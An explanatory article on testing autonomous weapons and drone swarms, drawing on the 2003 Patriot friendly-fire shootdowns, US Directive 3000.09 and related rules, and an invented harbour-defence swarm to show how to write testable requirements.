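# Testing autonomous weapons and drone swarms before deployment

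## What is tested, and why the missing operator changes the test

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can fit that definition, as can a group of armed drones that finds and attacks intruders on its own. Armed forces test weapons before deployment to find faults and to decide whether ordinary users can rely on them. When they test an autonomous weapon, they also have to check the choices that software now makes in place of a person. Several official inquiries documented how such choices went wrong with the American Patriot air-defence system in 2003.

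### The Patriot engagements of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a control station sees the results as symbols on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other traits, including the lack of a friendly reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado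 met them as it started its descent. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, interrogated the track, got no answer and fired.

The battery received no reply from the Tornado for two reasons. Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by sending a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. This may have prevented them from getting the codes, and it certainly prevented them from seeing the wider air picture.

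According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. By any of these accounts, the crew had little to go on except the computer's label, which they had been trained to trust. The board thought the label would probably have changed with the aircraft's path if they had waited. US Central Command nevertheless found no negligence. The crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For a tester, this is more troubling than a finding of blame, because it means the aircraft could be shot down without anyone breaking a rule.

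On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. Accounts of the cause conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, grew more confident as their reports agreed, and launched on the command centre's order. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a false missile track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In this account, commanders had put the launchers on standby to get a second look at each target. An officer who meant only to prepare them then ordered them back to "ready", and a battery in automatic mode fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile where the track had been, but found the F/A-18. The first account points to testing how units confirm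 each other's reports, and the second to testing whether officers know what a change of setting will trigger.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile site. The board cautioned that the data were often not enough to establish exact causes. It was more direct in stating that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises, and that the data sharing commanders assumed between air-defence systems largely did not exist.

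### What the earlier tests had left out

Hawley reviewed some twenty years of reports and found that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot's automatic logic misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully fix the fault, and information about it did not reach operator training. The programme assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. Test planners treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance, and often measured it by questionnaire.

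A conventional missile trial tests whether the interceptor reaches the object the operator chose. US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In such a trial, the system would have scored close to full marks, with the friendly aircraft counted as hits. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

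The errors were also rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns is roughly one in 20,000, though this is a crude rate because many sorties probably never came near a battery. But the batteries engaged only nine real targets, so the two errors made up 18% of all engagements. A test with a few dozen friendly aircraft would almost certainly have revealed no errors.

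### The terms a tester needs

US policy separates weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets. The directive classifies a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop it, and calls this type "operator-supervised".

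Patriot can fall on either side of that line, depending on its mode. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The difference can be small in practice. By the RAF's account, the Patriot crew in the Tornado case did decide to launch the missile, but they relied on a label that they had neither the time nor the information to question.

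Testers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in its real setting. Patriot's classification criteria could pass verification, since the Tornado's flight profile matched what the designers had written down, but they failed validation because crews in Kuwait needed criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A similar mismatch dated from the system's origins. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly.

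A developmental test looks for faults and measures performance against the specification while the design can still change. An operational test puts the system in the hands of ordinary users in realistic conditions and judges whether it is fit for use. Either can give misleading results if the people taking part are unprepared. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the failures of 2003, and Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements were still all too frequent. The crews were poorly trained, so it was hard to tell how much of the result was due to the software.

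### The loop that the operator used to close

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes what an autonomous system does as a repeating loop: observe, orient, decide, act. The system senses its surroundings, interprets what it has sensed, chooses what to do and does it, and the result changes what it senses next. The table maps the Tornado engagement onto these stages.

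| Stage | The Tornado engagement | What a tester examines |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Radar tracked a real aircraft, but no friendly reply came | Noise, calibration, weather, sensor failure |
| Interpret | The computer labelled the track an anti-radiation missile | Whether labels stay correct in unfamiliar settings |
| Decide | The crew accepted the label and fired | Unusual situations, conflicting goals, time limits |
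| Act | The missile reached the aircraft | Physical limits, reliability, control |

A conventional missile trial concentrates on the bottom row because a competent person is supposed to catch errors earlier, such as an odd reading or an "enemy missile" that is flying a normal approach to a friendly runway. If that person is removed or has no time to act, an error at the top of the table can pass unchecked to the bottom. The guidebook warns that delay, noise or miscalibration in one part of the loop can grow as it passes through the others, and that a whole system can fail although every component seems to function. Testing the radar, the classifier and the missile separately is therefore not enough to test the weapon.

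### Why more firing trials do not solve it

Running the whole loop many times on a test range can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations the system could face. Weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy tactics all vary, and their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

Engineers have always tested a sample of cases. A missile that flies well at five kilometres and at fifteen will probably fly well at ten, because known physics connects the cases. Software that classifies and chooses can pass two trials and still fail in a case between them, because a slight change in the input can cross a threshold and reverse the decision. This happened when a Tornado jet began a routine descent and was misclassified as a missile.

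When people have written the rules, a tester can at least read the code and look for the thresholds, although the guidebook notes that this also fails for very large programs. A learned component has no such rules to read. Its behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, which may not be the patterns its makers intended. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but actually brakes for a certain shade of red. It would pass every trial with a real stop sign. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds the problem of "hidden AI", where testers don't know that a system contains a learned component and so may not look for this kind of fault.

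Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, as the guidebook explicitly states. A pilot or gunner has years of training in what not to do, and most of it is not written in any specification. When the software acts alone, the designer has to anticipate the cases that training would have covered, and the tester has to find the ones the designer missed.

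The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control of Patriot, and Hawley's 2007 study agreed, but by 2017 Hawley doubted that this would work. People are very poor at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then overruling it within seconds, and an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. The Board also accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation. Hawley's later view seems safer for testers to adopt. Patriot's developers took for granted how many errors supervision would prevent. It may well prevent some, but testers need to measure how many, using real crews and false alarms that the crews have not been warned about.

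### What a swarm adds

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that the behaviour of each depends on the others. In the harbour example, an invented case, one operator supervises twelve interceptor drones, from two makers, that guard a port against attack drones. Each interceptor goes for the nearest intruder, and each does well when tested alone. But if two intruders arrive from different sides and all twelve interceptors are closer to the first, they all pursue it and the second flies in unopposed. The failure comes from how the drones' actions combine, although none of them has malfunctioned. Engineers call such group-level patterns emergent behaviour.

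Agreement between members of a swarm can also mislead. Suppose each interceptor mistakes a returning police drone for an attacker once in 100 encounters, and the swarm attacks only when three interceptors agree. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million encounters (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if they run the same recognition software and see the police drone from the same side, they may all be wrong together nearly once in 100. Testing drones one at a time cannot distinguish these two swarms, because each drone's error rate is 1% in both. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, three groups of operators similarly treated each other's reports as confirmation, and all of them were wrong.

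### Four meanings of "standardised"

Calls for standardised testing conflate four things that a buyer needs to distinguish. If both makers in the harbour example say that their drones passed a standardised test, they may mean that testers followed the same procedure, with the same steps, number of runs and rules for discarding a spoiled run. They may also mean that testers used the same measures, such as wrong engagements per hundred encounters with harmless craft, or the same conditions, such as equal haze and boat traffic, or the same pass mark.

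Tests can share procedures, measures, conditions or a passing standard without sharing the others. One maker may report 98% correct recognition on a clear day and another 94% in rain. Even if both used identical procedures and measures, these figures do not show which drone is better. CNAS asks for testable measures and for common, validated simulation tools. These would help with the measures and the conditions but would not settle what score is good enough.

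The Department of Defense directive also treats these matters separately. It has one official oversee standards and metrics for developmental testing and another oversee standards for realistic operational testing, and it lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the priorities for research. A common pass mark is the hardest of the four to justify. The directive ties the required standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Those consequences are much worse over a port full of fishing boats than over empty sea, so an error rate that is tolerable for a drone over empty sea may be unacceptable for the same drone over the port.

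## The rules that require testing, and what they leave open

The most detailed published rules on testing autonomous weapons are American. Two of them bind the US armed forces. Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for operational tests of systems that use AI. The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is only advice. None of the three binds a drone maker unless its contract requires it to follow them, so a tester who needs the maker's training data or an extra week of trials should read the contract first.

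### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as an article on the defence website War on the Rocks points out, but it makes testing and approval conditions of use. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, that failures will be rare and limited, and that each engagement will stay within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot keep to those limits must break off or get input from its operator. In the harbour example, testers could check this by luring an interceptor past the harbour limits and seeing whether it turns back.

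Section 3 contains the testing duties. They apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, whichever purchasing route a weapon takes and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees it. In outline, the service responsible must:

- verify and validate the hardware and software, with repeated cyber tests
- run realistic developmental and operational tests, and analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour
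- show that any AI is as robust as its design requirements demand
- confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy on new input data
- test later changes, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features

The reprogramming duty is unusual because checking it involves testing the people who maintain the weapon as well as the weapon. In the harbour example, testers could present an attack drone of an unfamiliar shape and time how long the makers take to deliver software that recognises both it and the old ones, though the directive sets no time limit.

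How much retesting a change needs depends partly on what it lets the weapon do. Suppose each interceptor can patrol, pursue, attack or return to base, and an update lets a returning drone attack an intruder it meets. The drone can now go straight from "return" to "attack", although none of the four behaviours is new. Under the directive, the director of operational testing may order a new operational test of the whole system after a change of this kind.

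### The senior reviews and the weapons that skip them

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The checks move from plans to evidence:

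| Matter | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real interfaces, doctrine and training |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions |
| Correction | No separate check | Engineers have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough |
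| Monitoring | No separate check | A scheme is in place to notice changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

"Fielding" means operational use, including of a prototype, but not use in exercises or experiments. A unit could therefore fly an unapproved swarm in an exercise but could not guard a real port with it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, but the directive does not define how large the change must be.

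Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select objects and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

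The harbour example fits the exemption for defending staffed bases because an operator supervises the interceptors, the targets are uncrewed drones, and people work in the port. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit it too, so the weapon that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably not need a senior review today. The drafters presumably allowed the exemption because defenders have no time to approve each shot and a missile or drone has no one aboard. That reasoning holds only if the software labels the object correctly, and Patriot's software mislabelled the Tornado.

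An exempt weapon must still meet the testing duties in Section 3 and pass a legal review. The department's purchasing rules must also require a written record of why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A tester should ask for this record, because the tests need to cover the conditions that justify the exemption. If a commander later sends the harbour interceptors out to sea to hunt the boats that launch the attack drones, that is no longer local defence, and the commander needs specific approval.

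In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements in Section 3, so they still apply, but senior officials lose a meeting where they could have noticed that the tests were inadequate. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a law that requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of such waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Congress must also be notified of any change to the directive within 30 days and receive annual reports on approvals through 2029.

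The public learns much less. Two DefenseScoop articles, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) and *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), report that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had been through the process and that the department still disclosed little three years later. Testers outside the government therefore have no published example of a successful review to compare their own evidence with.

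### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, an order to speed up the use of AI in national security. It gave the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

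The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the one to work from. The text may now change yearly, and a programme that takes three years to develop could begin under one version and reach its fielding review under another, so a test plan should record which version it follows.

Part of the argument over the revision is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to include the chain of software that connects sensors to weapons. The duties in Section 3 would cover the harbour's shared radar picture and target-assignment software if these counted as part of the weapon. If only the drones counted, two test programmes could both miss a fault in the shared software.

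The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a June 2026 draft of the annual defense bill that would put the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. This would make it harder for a defense secretary to drop the phrase, but testers would still find it just as difficult to measure.

### The manual for operational tests

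The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, took effect in December 2024 and appears to still be current. It requires testers to evaluate an AI model as part of the complete weapon and with the weapon's crew, not only by itself. Testers must define the range of situations in which the weapon will operate, gather evidence across that whole range, and record unexpected outcomes. They must also withhold some test data from the developers.

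Several requirements address what the Patriot tests missed. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The test agency must also define what makes a test adequate. One suggested measure is how closely the test data match the environment where the weapon will operate. A test of the harbour drones on a clear inland range would score poorly on that measure, however well the drones performed.

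The manual also requires programme managers to make sure that test agencies can get the AI models' training data and technical specifications. Test agencies are supposed to help write the contracts that secure this access. This matters because a maker may regard its training data as a trade secret, and the tester has little leverage after the contract is signed.

The manual's biggest limit is that it mainly covers supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "attack drone" or "gull". It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a score, usually in simulation. The department plans to extend the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

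In the harbour example, the manual would cover software that learned to recognise attack drones from labelled pictures. If the makers used reinforcement learning for the part that assigns interceptors to intruders, the manual's procedures would not apply to that part, even though it could send all twelve drones after the same target. Directive 3000.09 would still require the armed force to test it and analyse emergent behaviour, but the testers would have to find and justify their own method.

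The manual's exclusion of generative AI may matter less for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, refused to allow this use of its models because he said they were not reliable enough. But the June 2026 order directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available without delay, which makes the gap more pressing.

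The same order gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standardised methods for testing national security AI. These could eventually fill part of the gap. White House officials review them first, at the appropriate level of classification, so makers and allies may never see all of them. The order also defines robustness more strictly than many test plans do. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers who take this literally would have to fly the harbour drones in worse weather than the specification mentions.

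### Rules outside the United States

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI from office software to weapons, and makes identified people responsible for managing a system's risks throughout its life. It is broader than Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed systems, but it has no equivalent of the American panel that reviews autonomous weapons as a class. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to testing AI throughout its life within well-defined uses, in almost the same words as the Pentagon's ethical principles. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of test facilities across the alliance, but neither version contains a test procedure.

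China has no publicly known test standard for autonomous weapons, and many of its military standards are closed to outsiders. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Among other traits, these weapons cannot be stopped once started and can change their own behaviour beyond what people expect. A tester could check whether an operator can stop a weapon, but the paper does not describe how.

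Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has the widest reach. It obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews anyway. Article 36 prescribes no method and does not mention testing, but in practice a review of an autonomous weapon depends on tests. A lawyer can judge a rifle largely from its design. To judge whether the harbour interceptors can tell attack drones from police drones, the lawyer needs to know their error rates and the haze and traffic in which testers measured them, because a rate measured on a clear day supports a finding that the weapon is lawful only on clear days.

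The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group of government experts adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that risk assessments and mitigation measures should be part of design, development, testing and deployment, and another restates the duty of legal review. The group then had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

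*Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes the main dispute in the last stage of the talks. Several delegations wanted the text to require "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The United States consistently opposed fixed wording of this kind. Because the group works by consensus, one objector can block a text. For a tester, the difference between these phrases and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is smaller than the diplomatic dispute suggests, because someone would still have to decide how many seconds the harbour operator needs to stop an attack and how often the operator must succeed.

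### What is missing from all of them

None of these texts sets a score that a weapon must reach. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to explaining why. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. This is sensible, because a weapon that never fires can't defend anything, but it leaves whoever signs the approval to decide what level is acceptable.

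The choice can greatly change how often the swarm attacks harmless craft. Suppose 50 harmless craft come within range of the harbour drones each day. One approving official accepts a wrong attack in every 100 encounters, and another accepts one in every 10,000. The swarm would attack a harmless craft about every two days under the first standard and about every 200 days under the second. Both officials could truthfully say they had followed the directive. Civil aviation shows that regulators can publish a numerical limit. For large airliners, the accepted guidance sets it at about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. Weapons testers lack the fairly uniform activity and decades of accident records that help aviation regulators set such a limit.

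There is also no shared set of test scenarios, so a buyer still cannot compare one maker's clear-day score with another's score in rain. Makers would tune their software to a published set, so a workable version would probably need a secret part that changes each year, as well as a public part that shows everyone what kinds of situation count.

The third gap is the lack of a way to certify a swarm. Directive 3000.09 requires an analysis of emergent behaviour but does not specify how many drones must fly together, for how long or in how many combinations. It also does not settle what an approval covers when two makers' drones depend on each other. If one maker changes how its interceptors claim targets, the other maker's interceptors will behave differently even though their software is unchanged. A narrow reading of the directive would require new tests only for the maker that made the change.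 The safer reading treats the whole swarm as the weapon and requires a new test of the group whenever any member's coordination changes.

### Who oversees US testing now

The Pentagon's independent tester is the director of operational test and evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983. The director answers to the defense secretary and reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the director approves the operational test plans for major programmes and decides what data the services must collect after fielding.

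In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The directive still lists as many duties for the office as it did before the cuts. The services kept their own operational test agencies, which are separate from the offices that develop weapons but answer to the service that wants to buy them.

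The offices that buy drones have meanwhile gained power. On 1 July 2026 the department created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. According to the official statement in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager directs all uncrewed programmes and their funding, including those of the services and of the task force for countering drones. The stated aim is to develop, buy and field systems faster, and the statement does not mention testing. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, who therefore oversees the push to field drones and also decides whether to waive the senior reviews.

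Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is supposed to bring the military's drone efforts under one four-star commander. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the command will overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. It is still mostly a plan: *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and a deadline of 7 January for proposing a commander to the president. The command needs legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress does not act. Nothing published so far says who would test the drones the command buys, or whether those testers would answer to its commander.

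### Speed and independence

Hegseth bases his case for speed on Ukraine. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him as saying the lesson is that no single type of drone wins wars and that armed forces need a system built to adapt. If attackers change their drones every few weeks, a six-month test may approve software that the attackers have already learned to evade. Delay can also get people hurt, because the port has to rely on its existing defences while testers examine the harbour interceptors, and those defences may be worse. The June 2026 order blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", although it also calls for rigorous testing.

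A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego put the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risk if it compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement. The Patriot record supports this concern, but it also shows that independent testing is not enough, since the developers did not fully fix a fault that operational tests had found. Someone must also have the power to delay a programme until its developers respond. US law gives the central test office some of that power, because a major programme cannot move to full production until the office's director has reported on its operational tests. Many cheap drone programmes are too small for this rule to apply.

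The case for speed is strongest against slow procedures, such as consecutive reviews or test ranges that programmes must book months ahead, and much weaker as a reason to let developers judge their own weapons. Independent testers can work quickly if they join a programme early, automate repeat tests and keep a range ready, but this takes people, and the 2025 cuts removed about half of the central office's staff.

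The pressure is greatest on counter-drone weapons like those in the harbour example. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the guidance Hegseth issued on them in October. He issued a corrected version in November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the guidance is meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding these weapons. Many of them are already exempt from the senior reviews because they defend staffed bases under an operator's supervision. For a system like the harbour swarm, the service's own test agency and the legal reviewer may be the only people outside the programme who examine the evidence before the drones go on duty.

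## Writing requirements that a test can check

A requirement is testable if two people who watch the same trial have to agree on whether the system met it. "Defend the port and avoid friendly aircraft" is not testable. If the swarm stops five of six attack drones and the sixth sets a fuel tank on fire, observers could disagree about whether the swarm defended the port. They could also disagree about whether a private survey drone counts as friendly.

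According to the Department of Defense guidebook, plans for using a weapon traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because human crews can infer them, but the designers and testers of an autonomous system need them in writing. The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. If engineers write very narrow rules, they may contradict themselves by forbidding the arm to touch objects while ordering it to grasp the tool, or they may list objects to avoid and miss any that turn up later. If they remove every detailed rule as untestable, the designer has little more to work from than "avoid objects".

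Pentagon policy calls for testers to take part while requirements are being drafted, but the guidebook says their part has often been minimal. The 2023 Department of Defense directive makes one official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that is not AI. For the AI, it asks only for testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice, which is less specific than setting a limit on how often the software may mistake a police drone for an attacker.

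### The harbour example in full

The invented port has fuel tanks at its centre, a ferry terminal and a police station that flies its own drones. Twelve interceptors, six from each maker, guard it under these terms:

- Area: a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, centred on the fuel tanks. The interceptors may not attack outside it.
- Targets: attack drones of three known types, up to six at a time, flying at up to 50 metres per second.
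- Objects they must not attack: police and survey drones, helicopters, light aircraft, boats, birds, people, and anything the software cannot identify. About 50 harmless craft come within range each day.
- Communications: each interceptor has a radio link to a control station, where shared software combines the radar tracks and assigns targets. The interceptors also exchange messages about which targets they have taken. Jamming can cut these links.
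- Operator: one person switches the swarm on. It then selects and attacks targets by itself, but the operator sees each selection at least 10 seconds before an attack begins and can order a stop.
- Conditions: day or night, visibility down to 2 kilometres, wind up to 12 metres per second, and up to 30 boats and five harmless aircraft in the circle at once.

An attack drone at full speed flies from the edge of the circle to the tanks in 100 seconds, so it gets 500 metres closer during the operator's 10 seconds. Allowing 30 seconds would give the operator a better chance of spotting a mistake, but the drone would get 1.5 kilometres closer in that time.

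### From the mission to the decisions

The guidebook derives requirements for autonomy from the mission. The writers work out which decisions the system must make, what knowledge each one needs, how to tell a good decision from a bad one, and the conditions in which the decision must hold. For the harbour, the conditions are those listed above, and three of the decisions look like this:

| Decision | Knowledge needed | A good decision |
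|---|---|---|
| Is this craft a target? | Its type, position and course, and any friendly reply | Selects attack drones and nothing else |
| Continue, stop or ask the operator? | The operator's orders, the state of the link, the edge of the circle, the latest label | Attacks only while the operator can still stop it |
| Which interceptor takes which target? | The positions of all interceptors and intruders, and the targets already taken | Leaves no intruder unopposed while an interceptor is free |

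Testers can use the middle column to find a problem before any flight test. Suppose one maker's drones report the intruders they see only every five seconds. An attack drone can move 250 metres between reports, so the other maker's interceptors may choose badly however good their software is. Testers should check that the interceptors can get the information in time before judging how the software uses it.

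### Three poor requirements, rewritten

A first draft on recognition might read: "The interceptors shall reliably distinguish hostile drones from friendly aircraft." It has no number, and it ignores boats and birds, which are neither hostile nor friendly. A testable version is:

> In each stated condition, the swarm selects as targets no more than 1 in 1,000 of the harmless craft and other objects that come within range, and it selects at least 95 in 100 attack drones while they are 2 kilometres or more from the tanks.

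The words "in each stated condition" stop a maker from hiding a bad result in an average. If 5% of encounters happen in haze and all the errors occur there, an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1 in 50 in haze. The requirement also covers selections, not completed attacks, so a wrong selection counts as an error even if the operator stops the attack. The operator needs a separate requirement, such as stopping at least nine in ten wrong selections. Together, the two requirements would allow one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters. Testers would need thousands of encounters just to show that the software meets its requirement.

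On stopping, a draft might simply echo the directive: "The interceptor shall break off or consult the operator when appropriate." Testers cannot score "when appropriate". They could score this:

> An interceptor breaks off within 2 seconds if the operator orders a stop, if its target leaves the circle, or if the software no longer labels the target an attack drone. If the two makers' software gives a craft two different labels, no interceptor attacks it until the operator decides. An interceptor that loses contact with the operator for 5 seconds breaks off and returns to base.

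The drawback of the last sentence is that an attacker with a jammer could send the whole swarm home. The port might prefer to let an interceptor that loses its link finish an attack it has already begun. But the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and no one can stop an interceptor without a link. Testers can check either rule once someone has chosen one.

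Permission to attack can also become unclear with time. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A tester could not score that engagement unless the requirement stated when the permission expires.

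For coordination, "drones from both makers shall cooperate seamlessly" could become:

> Within 5 seconds of an attack drone entering the circle, one or two interceptors are pursuing it, regardless of who made them. If an interceptor drops out, another takes over its target within 5 seconds.

This would catch the fault in which all twelve interceptors chase the first intruder. The largest expected raid has six intruders, and sending two interceptors after each uses all twelve, so a single breakdown during that raid tests whether the swarm can divide the remaining interceptors among the intruders. The requirement does not prescribe how the drones divide up the targets, because the guidebook advises specifying what a system should do and leaving the method open unless it matters. Testers cannot check the requirement from flight paths alone, since two interceptors flying side by side may be chasing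 different intruders. The contract should therefore require both makers to record each drone's target against a common clock.

These numbers will probably need revising. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs warn in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a paper from the British defence company QinetiQ, that a new version of a system may reach acceptance testing while its users are still changing how they plan to use it. Testers should therefore record the versions of both the requirement and the software with each result.

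### Operating states and the changes between them

The stopping rule depends on what an interceptor is doing when the order arrives. The directive calls this its operating state, defined as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. A simple one for a harbour interceptor has four states:

| From | To patrol | To pursue | To attack | To return |
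|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | – | Software assigns a target | Never | Low battery or lost link |
| Pursue | Stop order or other reason to break off | – | The operator has had 10 seconds to object | Low battery or lost link |
| Attack | Stop order, other reason to break off, or a miss | Never | – | Low battery or lost link |
| Return | After a check at base | Never | Never | – |

For each of the eight permitted changes in the matrix, testers check that the right trigger causes it and that similar triggers do not. They also try to cause each of the four forbidden changes, for instance by flying an attack drone directly past an interceptor on its way home.

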